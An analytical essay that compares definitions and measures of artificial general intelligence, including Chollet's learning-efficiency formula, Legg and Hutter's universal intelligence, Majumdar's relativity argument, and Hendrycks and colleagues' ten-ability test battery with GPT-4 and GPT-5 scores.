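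François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence is based on acquiring new skills, gave his own version of the standard in a 2024 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, he wanted to see a model adapt on the fly to something novel that was not in its training data. He also wanted to know how a model had reached its score, because he would attribute a good score to memory if its developers had trained it on millions of similar puzzles.

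Another difficulty is determining who did the finding out. The DeepLearning.AI piece *large language models are general but not that general* describes how a leading lab might improve a model at a particular programming language or a niche in healthcare. Researchers laboriously find or generate data for that task, then train the model on it. The model then knows how to do the task, but the researchers found out how to teach it.

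Future AI systems might do this work themselves. In the comments under his 2025 essay, Byrnes discusses an AI that has to run a restaurant. He says people who expect language models to become AGI usually describe a research project, in which someone collects emails and files from many successful restaurateurs or builds a simulated restaurant for the AI to practice in. Human restaurant owners don't learn the trade that way. Another commenter saw no important difference, because either way, some process produces an AI that can run the restaurant.

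The commenter is right if the AI carries out the whole process without human researchers, because by the functional standard the model and its training process have together figured out how to run a restaurant. But as Byrnes points out, the process may be slow or expensive in practice, and sometimes the necessary data won't exist, whereas a person who takes over a restaurant in an unusual town can start by learning from the customers who walk in.

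Outsiders usually don't know what a model's training data contains, so the most convincing tests use things that could not have been in it, such as an organization's confidential procedures or a game invented after the training ended. One could also train a model only on text from before a certain year and ask it for discoveries that people made later, but it would be hard to choose how many years later. If the gap is short, the model might make them by combining ideas that were already in print. If the gap is 80 years, the model would need to make discoveries that almost no human could make, so failing wouldn't show that it can't figure things out.

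### How good at it the system must be

The same problem affects Byrnes's own examples. In the 2024 FAQ, someone gives an AI seed capital and asks it to found a company, and it does so as skillfully as the most competent and experienced human CEO who works only remotely. In 2025 he wrote that existing AI was nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human intervention, but very few people can build a company that size either.

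*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to standards like this. People are the usual example of general intelligence, so a definition that almost all of them fail must be wrong. The post traces the mistake to the phrase "anything a human can do", which sounds like an ordinary human level but includes everything Einstein did. To meet it, a system would have to match the geniuses in every field at once, which no person has ever done.

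The post proposes a set of names instead. "Baby AGI" can solve new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average, and the post says it already existed in 2025. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person but may lack abilities such as long-term memory. "Strong AGI" can do everything the average person can do on a computer. A system that matches the best humans at everything already counts as artificial superintelligence (ASI).

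Byrnes answered that the billion-dollar company was an example of something AI could not yet do, not part of his definition. He had picked it for people who think an AI that can answer very hard exam questions has nothing left to learn. The critic agreed that AGI is about figuring things out, but replied that people differ enormously in how well they do it. The critic's example was that a genius who is given an explanation of basic calculus will solve a differential equation without much difficulty, while an average person won't.

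Byrnes's answer clears up the misunderstanding, but it leaves his definition without a required level of performance. Grady and Huang left that parameter open, among others, and the contrast between knowing how and finding out how doesn't set it.

I suspect the company example also hides Byrnes's main point. In the same passage of the 2025 essay, he imagines humans who, like the AI of the time, could do bits of the work of running a company but would need angels to keep assigning them tasks and keep the project on track. This is a point about independence over a long period, which doesn't require genius. Plenty of ordinary people run a laundromat for years without anyone telling them what to do next. Running a shop, as the AI in San Francisco did at a loss, is a fairer test of this independence than running a billion-dollar company would be.

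Another reader argued the reverse of the post's title, that a definition of AGI is bad if it *includes* most humans. This reader said that humanity's interesting achievements come from abilities most people lack, and that for years people had used "AGI" for the kind of AI that might endanger everyone. The critic replied that the best-known warnings, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, are about superintelligence, not AGI. That is true of the book's title, but many people used the terms loosely, so past usage doesn't settle how to define AGI.

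### Which humans to compare with

Most definitions put the bar at "the human level", and Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), goes through what that could mean.

AI could also be compared with an average adult, or someone picked at random. Todd doesn't find this very interesting, because employers hire people who specialize in the job. The standard is also very low for chess or differential equations, which most people can't do at all, and much higher for things that nearly everyone can do. Todd judged that the models of early 2026 could win gold at the mathematics Olympiad but were worse than almost all humans at getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or at running a vending machine while someone tries to scam them. Those judgments no longer describe current AI. By the fall, GPT-6 Astra could get nearly everything right on a test in unfamiliar interactive environments. But they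 still show how a system can be far above the average person at some tasks and far below at others.

Todd prefers to compare AI with skilled people, as Morris and colleagues do. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* sets out their scale, which continues beyond "Competent" through "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". An expert AGI matches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a superhuman one beats everybody.

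An employer would naturally use this standard, but it fits poorly with Byrnes's distinction. A good accountant is good largely because of what she already knows. An AI that could learn accounting from scratch in a week would fail the comparison on its first day, even though it would be remarkably good at figuring things out. A model that had learned the contents of every accounting textbook in training might pass without figuring anything out.

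Todd uses the human level as a benchmark because of what would follow from reaching it. AI with a narrower range of abilities than people remains a tool that makes them more productive. AI that can do almost everything people do would be more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species, and might do the research that produces the next AI. But Todd also notes that a system that was superb at science and bad at most other jobs could transform the world too, so the consequences don't depend entirely on matching the full range of human abilities.

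Todd and the LessWrong critic both want to warn people about what is coming, but they disagree about how high the bar for AGI should be. Todd worries that if we call current systems AGI, people will see that life is fairly normal and decide that AGI is no big deal. The critic worries that if the bar is very high, people will keep saying "it's not AGI" until it is too late. Neither offers evidence about how the public reacts to either use of the word.

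Comparing a system with the best human at each task gives a clearer result, because no individual passes. Only humanity as a whole does, or perhaps a very large organization. AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calls a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks a "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI". It sets a higher bar for superintelligence, which must exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

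The comparison that best fits the idea of figuring things out is with the median human after a month of training, which a commenter under the LessWrong post suggested. Most people don't know the rules of chess, but almost anyone could learn to play a reasonable game in a month, so an AGI should be able to as well. The critic liked this and added that the AI should get the same training if it needs it. The human and the AI then both start without the skill, and the comparison is mostly about how well they acquire it.

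The length of the training would still need to be justified, since a month is long enough to learn a card game but not surgery. It's also unclear what would count as an equivalent month for a machine that can read thousands of books in that time. A reader of Todd's essay makes a related objection to every comparison with humans, because what people can do depends heavily on their tools and the time they have. A mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with the software package Mathematica.

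## Formal definitions of general intelligence

Byrnes mostly uses examples, such as inventing AlphaFold or running a restaurant, to explain what it means to figure things out. A formal definition has to specify which problems count and how much weight each one gets. The two best-known attempts, by Legg and Hutter and by Chollet, do this very differently. Both treat intelligence as a matter of degree, and neither sets a score at which a system becomes an AGI.

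### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, but if they are biased, it has to notice this from the results. Nobody tells the agent its goal in words, so it has to learn what brings reward, like a dog that learns a trick for treats.

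The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment: a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
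- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for all environments in E, and Υ is the total.

The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. An intelligent agent should bet on the simple pattern, and under these weights, doing so raises its score on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

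Suppose there are only three environments, with K = 2, 3 and 5. A specialist gets the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets half the reward in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | about 0.20 |

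The specialist is rated more intelligent even though it fails completely in two of the three environments. This ranking depends on the weights. With equal weights, the generalist would score higher, 0.5 to 0.33. It would also score higher if the specialist succeeded only in the second environment, because the specialist would then score 0.125.

Legg and Hutter expect most specialists to do badly on the full measure, which includes infinitely many environments. Deep Blue is superb at chess, but chess has a small weight because describing it takes a fairly long program, and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns in other environments. They rank it below a very basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten. That ranking makes sense if the aim is to measure generality. But they also wonder whether humans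 would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for human senses. If humans did score low, many people would conclude that the measure was flawed.

### Why nobody can compute the score

K cannot be computed in general. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. But to be sure that a program is the shortest one for a string, one would have to check that no shorter program prints it. Some of those shorter programs run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which of them will ever stop. So finding a short program that prints the string shows that K is at most the program's length, but not that K equals it.

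A short proof also shows that no program can compute K for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings and print the first one whose K is over a million bits. This program would be much shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print.

AIXI, an agent Hutter had devised earlier, would get the highest possible score, but it isn't computable either. It would consider every environment that could have produced its history, give simpler ones more weight, and choose the action with the highest expected future reward.

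For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest running an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments and replacing K with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test already used such a measure to grade letter puzzles. For example, the sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has complexity 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has complexity 12. People have taken the C-Test with plausible results, but it only covers prediction, and Legg and Hutter want an agent to act as well. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on approximating the full measure and acknowledged that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

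### The choice of reference machine

A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealized computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any K, because the same translator can go in front of every program. But K is in the exponent, so a one-bit change doubles or halves a weight. Suppose that on another machine the first environment in the table takes 3 bits and the second takes 2. The specialist's score falls to 0.125 while the generalist's stays at about 0.20, which reverses their ranking.

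Legg and Hutter knew about this problem, but expected that the choice between simple machines would hardly matter for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the measure "entirely subjective" and show that the choice can matter greatly if any machine is allowed. For example, some reference machines give 99.9 percent of the total weight to an environment in which one particular first action leads to full reward forever and any other leads to none. Any agent with a fixed first move then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, regardless of what it could do later. Leike and Hutter used similar constructions to prove that any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, can score almost as high as possible, and that AIXI can score almost as low as possible.

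They consider these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a good criterion for a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one using how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the probability distribution he sought doesn't exist. One could insist on a machine that translates easily to and from a standard one, but that requires choosing the standard.

The choice of machine matters less for pure prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a different machine adds only a limited number of wrong predictions when the sequence follows a computable rule. An agent that acts, however, may never recover from bad initial beliefs. If AIXI starts with a strong enough belief that deviating from its usual behavior leads to disaster, it never deviates and so never learns that the belief is false.

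Leike and Hutter's result means that the formula alone can't determine which of two closely matched agents is more intelligent. The result is about the worst case, though, and no sensible examiner would pick a machine that rewards doing nothing.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave the agent's use of computing resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. But their measure does give higher scores to agents that learn quickly from data. In one of their environments, the agent earns a reward whenever it switches between "up" and "down", and the reward halves every turn. An agent that needs ten turns to notice the pattern has less than a thousandth of the total reward left to earn.

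In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning. He argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, so that skill is weak evidence of how well the system would handle other tasks. He also distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. When engineers train a neural network to play a game, for example, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program.

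Roughly, a system's intelligence is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Value is how much the examiner cares about the task, and skill is the level of performance that counts as solving it. Chollet measures priors, experience, and generalization difficulty relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program that the system already contains before training. Experience is the total relevant information in training that was new to the system when it received it. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution program still missing given both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. The full formula also weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a system that learns the task only some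 of the time scores lower.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. In training, the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. If the test point at −0.1 is also true, this rule fails. A longer program that stores the training examples and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds, because it keeps information that was useless in training but helps on the test.

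Two systems might reach the same skill, 0.8, on a task with value 1. Both start with priors of 0.1, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5. For simplicity, each training step offers relevant information worth 0.04 until the system has learned the task. The fast learner needs 10 steps, so its experience is 0.4 and its score is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8. The slow learner needs 100 steps. Its experience is 4, because information counts as new until the learner absorbs it, and its score is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 4), or about 0.1. By this measure, the fast learner is about eight times as intelligent as the slow one. A third system whose programmers had built in the whole solution would score zero, because it would have nothing left to generalize.

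This score isn't computable either, since it also depends on shortest programs. The range of tasks and their values are subjective, which Chollet considers unavoidable. He rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale because humans are specialists too. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. He therefore proposes comparing AI with humans on tasks humans can learn, at the same level of skill, and accounting for what each knew at the start.

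### The dispute over learning efficiency

Language models train on far more text than any child hears, which counts against them under Chollet's definition. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, reply that a slow learner may become as able as a fast one. In a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one.

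Chollet could agree, because in his terms the two masters have the same skill. If both had to learn a new game, though, the one who needed only a year would probably learn it faster. Chen and colleagues' reply is stronger for a system that has already learned nearly everything people will ask of it, because slow learning then matters only for the rest, such as one company's confidential procedures or the customers of a restaurant in an unusual town.

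Elisa Freschi, a reader who quotes the passage, objects that the chess example understates the gap. A baby learns a language from very little data, and Freschi takes this as a sign that the baby recognizes patterns while the model depends on the quantity of data. Another reader, David Duffy, accepts that children need much less data but doubts that this makes the two kinds of learning incomparable.

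It's hard to say how large the gap is. One could try to close it by counting everything a child sees. In the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, one participant estimates that over 99 percent of the brain's sensory data is visual, but points out that people blind from birth are about as capable as everyone else. The volume of visual data is therefore unlikely to explain human intelligence. One could also credit the child with what evolution built into the brain. Chollet's formula counts that as priors, though he thinks evolution can pass on only limited knowledge, about things that stay the same over very long periods.

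With a language model, one also has to decide whether the learner being measured is the training algorithm or the finished model, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in a request. The training text counts as experience for the algorithm, while what the model learned from that text counts as part of its priors. Relevant text lowers the score either way, so by Chollet's measure the recruiting agent scores lower for its search if its model was trained on a lot of recruiting advice.

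Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) suggests that AI training may not have become much more data-efficient in recent years, and that developers have mostly broadened and improved the training data. If so, skill has grown much faster than intelligence in Chollet's sense. But this claim is an impression rather than a measurement, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score in unfamiliar interactive environments is some evidence that trained models have become better at learning new things.

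The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes the middle position that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but that the everyday idea of intelligence probably includes more. This seems right, since someone who learns slowly but reasons well about what they know isn't unintelligent.

### The relativity of AGI and the limits of certification

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no single sentence can define AGI. "Human-level intelligence" doesn't specify which humans or which tasks, and humans aren't fully general. "Able to solve any problem" is impossible to satisfy if it includes problems that no algorithm can solve. If it excludes them, the real definition is the list of problems that remain. "Able to learn anything" conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorem. Majumdar doesn't discuss "the ability to figure things out", but the same objection applies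 to it.

Majumdar's alternative defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each task occurs, a measure of performance, and a budget for resources such as time and computation. Majumdar considers the claim that a system is an AGI undefined, rather than false, unless these are specified. Given these specifications, an AGI must meet nine conditions: it must succeed at most tasks, adapt with limited practice, benefit from earlier tasks, combine its skills, withstand small changes, pursue high-level goals, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success, and respect constraints.

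The proof that AGI is relative to the mixture of tasks is simple: an agent that succeeds at one task and fails at another can qualify if only the first comes up, but not if only the second does. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that reasonable mixtures would lead to different verdicts. Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mixture can undo AGI status, but the proof only covers changes larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5 percent of tasks and an agent currently succeeds at every task in the mixture. If tasks it can't do come to make up 1 percent of the mixture, it still qualifies because it succeeds at the other 99 percent.

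Majumdar argues that no computer program can always correctly determine from an agent's description whether it is an AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial question about what programs do. For example, we can take any program P and build an agent that first runs P and then, if P stops, behaves exactly like a known AGI. This agent is an AGI only if P stops. A program that could always identify AGIs could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

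The argument requires agents and tasks to have finite descriptions that a computer can simulate. It also requires that some agents are AGIs and others are not, and that whether an agent is an AGI depends only on its behavior. The certifier must give a correct answer for every agent.

Applying the theorem here is a problem because it concerns arbitrary programs, including those that never stop, while Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. If the budget includes a time limit, the agent in the example fails if P takes too long, even if P would eventually have stopped. With a finite set of tasks and a time limit for each, a certifier could in principle run the agent on all of them. Certification might still be impossible with infinitely many tasks, but that would need a different proof.

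Even if the result holds, it rules out much less than it seems to. Rice's theorem also implies that no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether it adds numbers correctly, but programmers can still prove that a particular calculator program is correct. Similarly, examiners can test a particular agent on a random sample of tasks and estimate its failure rate. Majumdar concludes that plans for AI to improve itself are ill-posed if they depend on the AI certifying that it or its successor is an AGI. But an AI could keep improving its successors by testing them, without such a certificate.

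### What the formulas specify and what they cost

Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and disregard how an agent works inside, which makes their definition very close to Grady and Huang's in that respect. It also resembles Byrnes's idea, since the agent starts every environment without knowing which one it is in and has to find out. Chollet's definition is closer still to Byrnes's idea, because its formula subtracts credit for what the system already knew. The formal definitions also deal with most of the six parameters that "the ability to figure things out" leaves open.

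| Parameter | Legg and Hutter | Chollet | Majumdar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | All computable environments with limited total reward, with more weight on simple ones | A range of tasks that the examiner chooses | A set of tasks and their frequencies, which the examiner must state |
| Novelty | The agent doesn't know which environment it is in | Generalization difficulty and priors | The agent must adapt to tasks with limited practice |
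| Help | Observations and rewards only | Relevant information from training counts as experience | Tool use counts against the budget |
| Reliability | Part of the average reward | A required skill level, with a lower score if training sometimes fails | A required performance level and a tolerated failure rate |
| Cost | Left out | Information only | A stated budget |
| Comparison | None | Humans | None |

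Some of these choices would suit a buyer badly. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent that earns the full reward half the time and nothing otherwise scores the same as one that always earns half, though a hospital would care a lot about the difference. Chollet notes that his formula could include computation, time, energy and risk, but he leaves them out. Majumdar's framework can include nearly everything, but the examiner has to supply the numbers.

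The main drawback of the two formulas is that they are nearly unusable on real products. The founder in Grady and Huang's example can judge the recruiting agent at least partly by looking at its shortlist. Giving the agent an exact score under Legg and Hutter's formula would require knowing how it performs in infinitely many environments, most of which have nothing to do with recruiting. Chollet's formula would require working out how much of the shortest solution to the hiring problem was already in the model.

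Legg and Hutter have a good reply to the complaint that a definition of intelligence should be practical, which is to compare it with the definition of randomness. A truly random sequence has no pattern at all, and no set of tests can check for every possible pattern. If we defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. They think it is better to keep the strict definition and improve the tests. Any definition of AGI as a score on a fixed set of tests carries the same risk.

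## Definitions by a battery of tests of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid that risk in their October 2025 definition. They define an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. Versatility is roughly what Morris and colleagues call generality, and proficiency is the level of performance. To make this testable, they list ten abilities and describe tasks for each, without tying the definition to one fixed set of questions. An AI can earn up to 10 percentage points for each ability, and one that scores 100 percent is an AGI.

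### The theory behind the list

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists who studied how people's scores on different mental tests are related. People who do well on one test usually do fairly well on the rest, but some tests are more closely correlated than others. For example, someone who is good at repeating digits backwards is especially likely to be good at other tests of short-term memory. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to group tests by these correlations, and they treat each group as a sign of an underlying ability.

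The theory arranges abilities in three tiers. General intelligence, or *g*, is at the top and stands for what all the tests have in common. Below it are broad abilities, such as reasoning and processing speed, and below those are dozens of narrow ones, such as memory span. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025), nearly all major IQ tests have adopted this approach over the past three decades.

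Psychologists already had a definition of general intelligence, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that the debate about AGI has largely ignored their work. Hendrycks and colleagues use the abilities that psychologists identified, but their total score does not measure *g*. In people, skill at reasoning about unfamiliar problems strongly predicts performance on other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume that this holds for AI, and they weight all ten abilities equally because they don't know which matter most in a machine.

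### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | What the tasks involve | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognizing letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
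| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that learned habits alone can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
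| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Both models have very uneven abilities, a pattern people often call "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and nothing for storing memories. The models did best in areas where developers have vast amounts of training data.

Many of the scoring rules are strict. An AI gets the four points for not making things up only if, without web search, it makes something up on fewer than 5 percent of a set of factual questions. It gets the two points for visual reasoning only if it can do all the tasks, which include rotating shapes, reading charts and reading analog clocks. A system that could do everything except read clocks would therefore get zero, the score GPT-5 got.

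To test memory storage, the examiner gives the AI something new to remember, such as a 3,000-word story, a phone number or an invented cipher. The AI then has to recall or use it in a separate session, typically after the equivalent of 48 hours of other activity, with external tools such as web search turned off.

On-the-spot reasoning is the ability closest to figuring things out. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning, and working out what other people know or believe, but two points out of four for induction. The induction test uses private sets of Raven's matrices, which are grids of patterns with a missing piece, in one version with pictures and one with words. For each version, an AI gets one point for reaching the human median and two for reaching the 90th percentile.

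GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which is tested with a card game. The player sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as by color, and learns only whether each choice was right. Then the rule changes without warning, and the player has to notice this and find the new one. This is probably the battery's best test of figuring things out, but it is worth only one point out of 100. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score in unfamiliar interactive environments suggests that newer models would get that point.

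No scores for 2026 models seem to be available. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. On a different index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162. AI has clearly improved since GPT-5, but the combined index doesn't show how much of the improvement was in, say, memory rather than mathematics.

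### What equal weights allow

A system that is perfect in nine of the ten abilities but can't store new memories would score 90 percent, because each ability counts for 10 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves and compare the system to a person with amnesia. It might do very well in a job interview, but it couldn't learn the job, because it would start each day without knowing its colleagues' names, the company's procedures or the previous day's corrections. A system that scored 9 out of 10 in every ability would have the same total and could probably learn the job quite well.

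The total is the same whichever ability is missing. A system with vast knowledge and no on-the-spot reasoning could also score 90 percent, though it couldn't figure anything out. GPT-5 would gain seven points by becoming as fast as the standard requires, the same as it would gain by raising its memory storage score from 0 to 7 out of 10.

Different weights would help only a little. If memory storage counted for 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70, the system with amnesia would still score 70 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

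### Averages that punish gaps

One could also use a different kind of average. The ordinary, or arithmetic, mean adds up the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of 1/score for each ability, is even harder on low scores. Here are the results for a system that scores 100 percent in nine abilities and varies only in memory storage:

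| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63.1 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 91 | 79.4 | 52.6 |
| 50 | 95 | 93.3 | 90.9 |

Fourati proposes a measure that uses a family of averages with one adjustable number, *p*, which is 1 for the arithmetic mean, 0 for the geometric mean and −1 for the harmonic mean. Lowering *p* makes it harder for strengths to compensate for weaknesses. The measure is the average result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 percent and GPT-5's from 58 percent (an earlier figure for its total) to 24 percent.

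These figures depend partly on how one treats a zero. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, without which GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0 rather than 16 percent. Replacing its zero for memory storage with 1 percent would raise the geometric mean to about 39 percent. Fourati also argues that 24 percent is more realistic than 58 because GPT-5 scored only 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. But percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other, so this match may well be a coincidence.

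Penalizing gaps makes sense only if every ability on the list is essential. Fourati thinks so, and argues that a system that fails completely at memory or perception can't count as general. But someone born deaf might score zero for auditory processing, which would make their geometric mean zero even if they had a doctorate and a demanding job. Storing memories is probably essential for learning most jobs, but hearing is not. A test's designers have to judge whether each ability is essential, whichever averaging formula they use.

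### Tasks instead of datasets

An AI may score well on a dataset, a fixed collection of questions, without being able to do the task the dataset is supposed to represent, especially if its developers trained it on very similar questions. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore usually treat a good score on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They advise examiners to rephrase questions or use similar new ones, and to switch to better tests as these appear. They accept that two examiners may then give the same system different totals, and leave it to others to decide whether an examiner's judgment is reasonable.

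The paper also lists several limits. The battery leaves out physical skills, the sample questions are in English and not culturally neutral, and the knowledge tests cover only selected subjects. A score of 100 percent represents someone who has mastered everything on the battery, which is a much higher bar than "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks on Raven's matrices require reaching the 90th percentile, so about nine in ten people would fall short of 100 percent on those puzzles alone.

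### DeepMind's levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues grade performance and generality separately instead of adding up points. The current version of their scale calls the fourth level "Exceptional", formerly "Virtuoso". The scale's examples are from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
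| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

Rival definitions of AGI can fit at different levels of the scale. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at the first level and the one in OpenAI's charter at the fourth.

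A general system has to reach a level on most cognitive tasks, so it can't make up for widespread weakness by being superhuman at chess. It can still fail some tasks, though. Morris and colleagues decline to specify the share a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high and below 100 percent, because people aren't consistent across all tasks either. They also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. It is therefore unclear whether the system with amnesia could count as a Competent AGI. They call the ability to learn new skills a prerequisite for generality, which counts against the system unless retaining a skill for one session is enough.

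They don't propose a benchmark either, but they describe what one should be like. Since nobody can list everything a general system might do, testers should keep adding new tasks, including open-ended ones that need human judgment. A system would count as general once its remaining failures were too unusual to matter in practice.

Performance has five levels above "No AI", but generality has only two, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers a scale with several levels of generality. A finer scale would be useful for describing a system that handles all office work but nothing else, because such a system is much more general than Deep Blue and much less general than a person.

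### A profile without a total

In March 2026, a DeepMind team that included Morris and Legg proposed a way to test for general intelligence. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine the others. It leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware, but proposes measuring it separately.

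Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. They want a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education to do the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. The tasks should be private so that the AI can't have seen the answers in training. For each cognitive faculty, examiners would then calculate what percentage of the people the AI outperforms. They illustrate this only with imaginary systems, because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are still missing.

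The scores aren't combined into a total, so a 90 overall couldn't obscure the weakness of the system with amnesia. One of the profiles they describe is of a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties. Far fewer than half of people would do that. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would, but the proportion is higher because they are related.

### Whether a mind has to look human

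All these lists come from the study of human minds, so they may assume that any mind must resemble a human one. For example, an examiner who turns off the notes that an agent's harness keeps, and then gives the agent a zero for memory, has tested only part of the agent.

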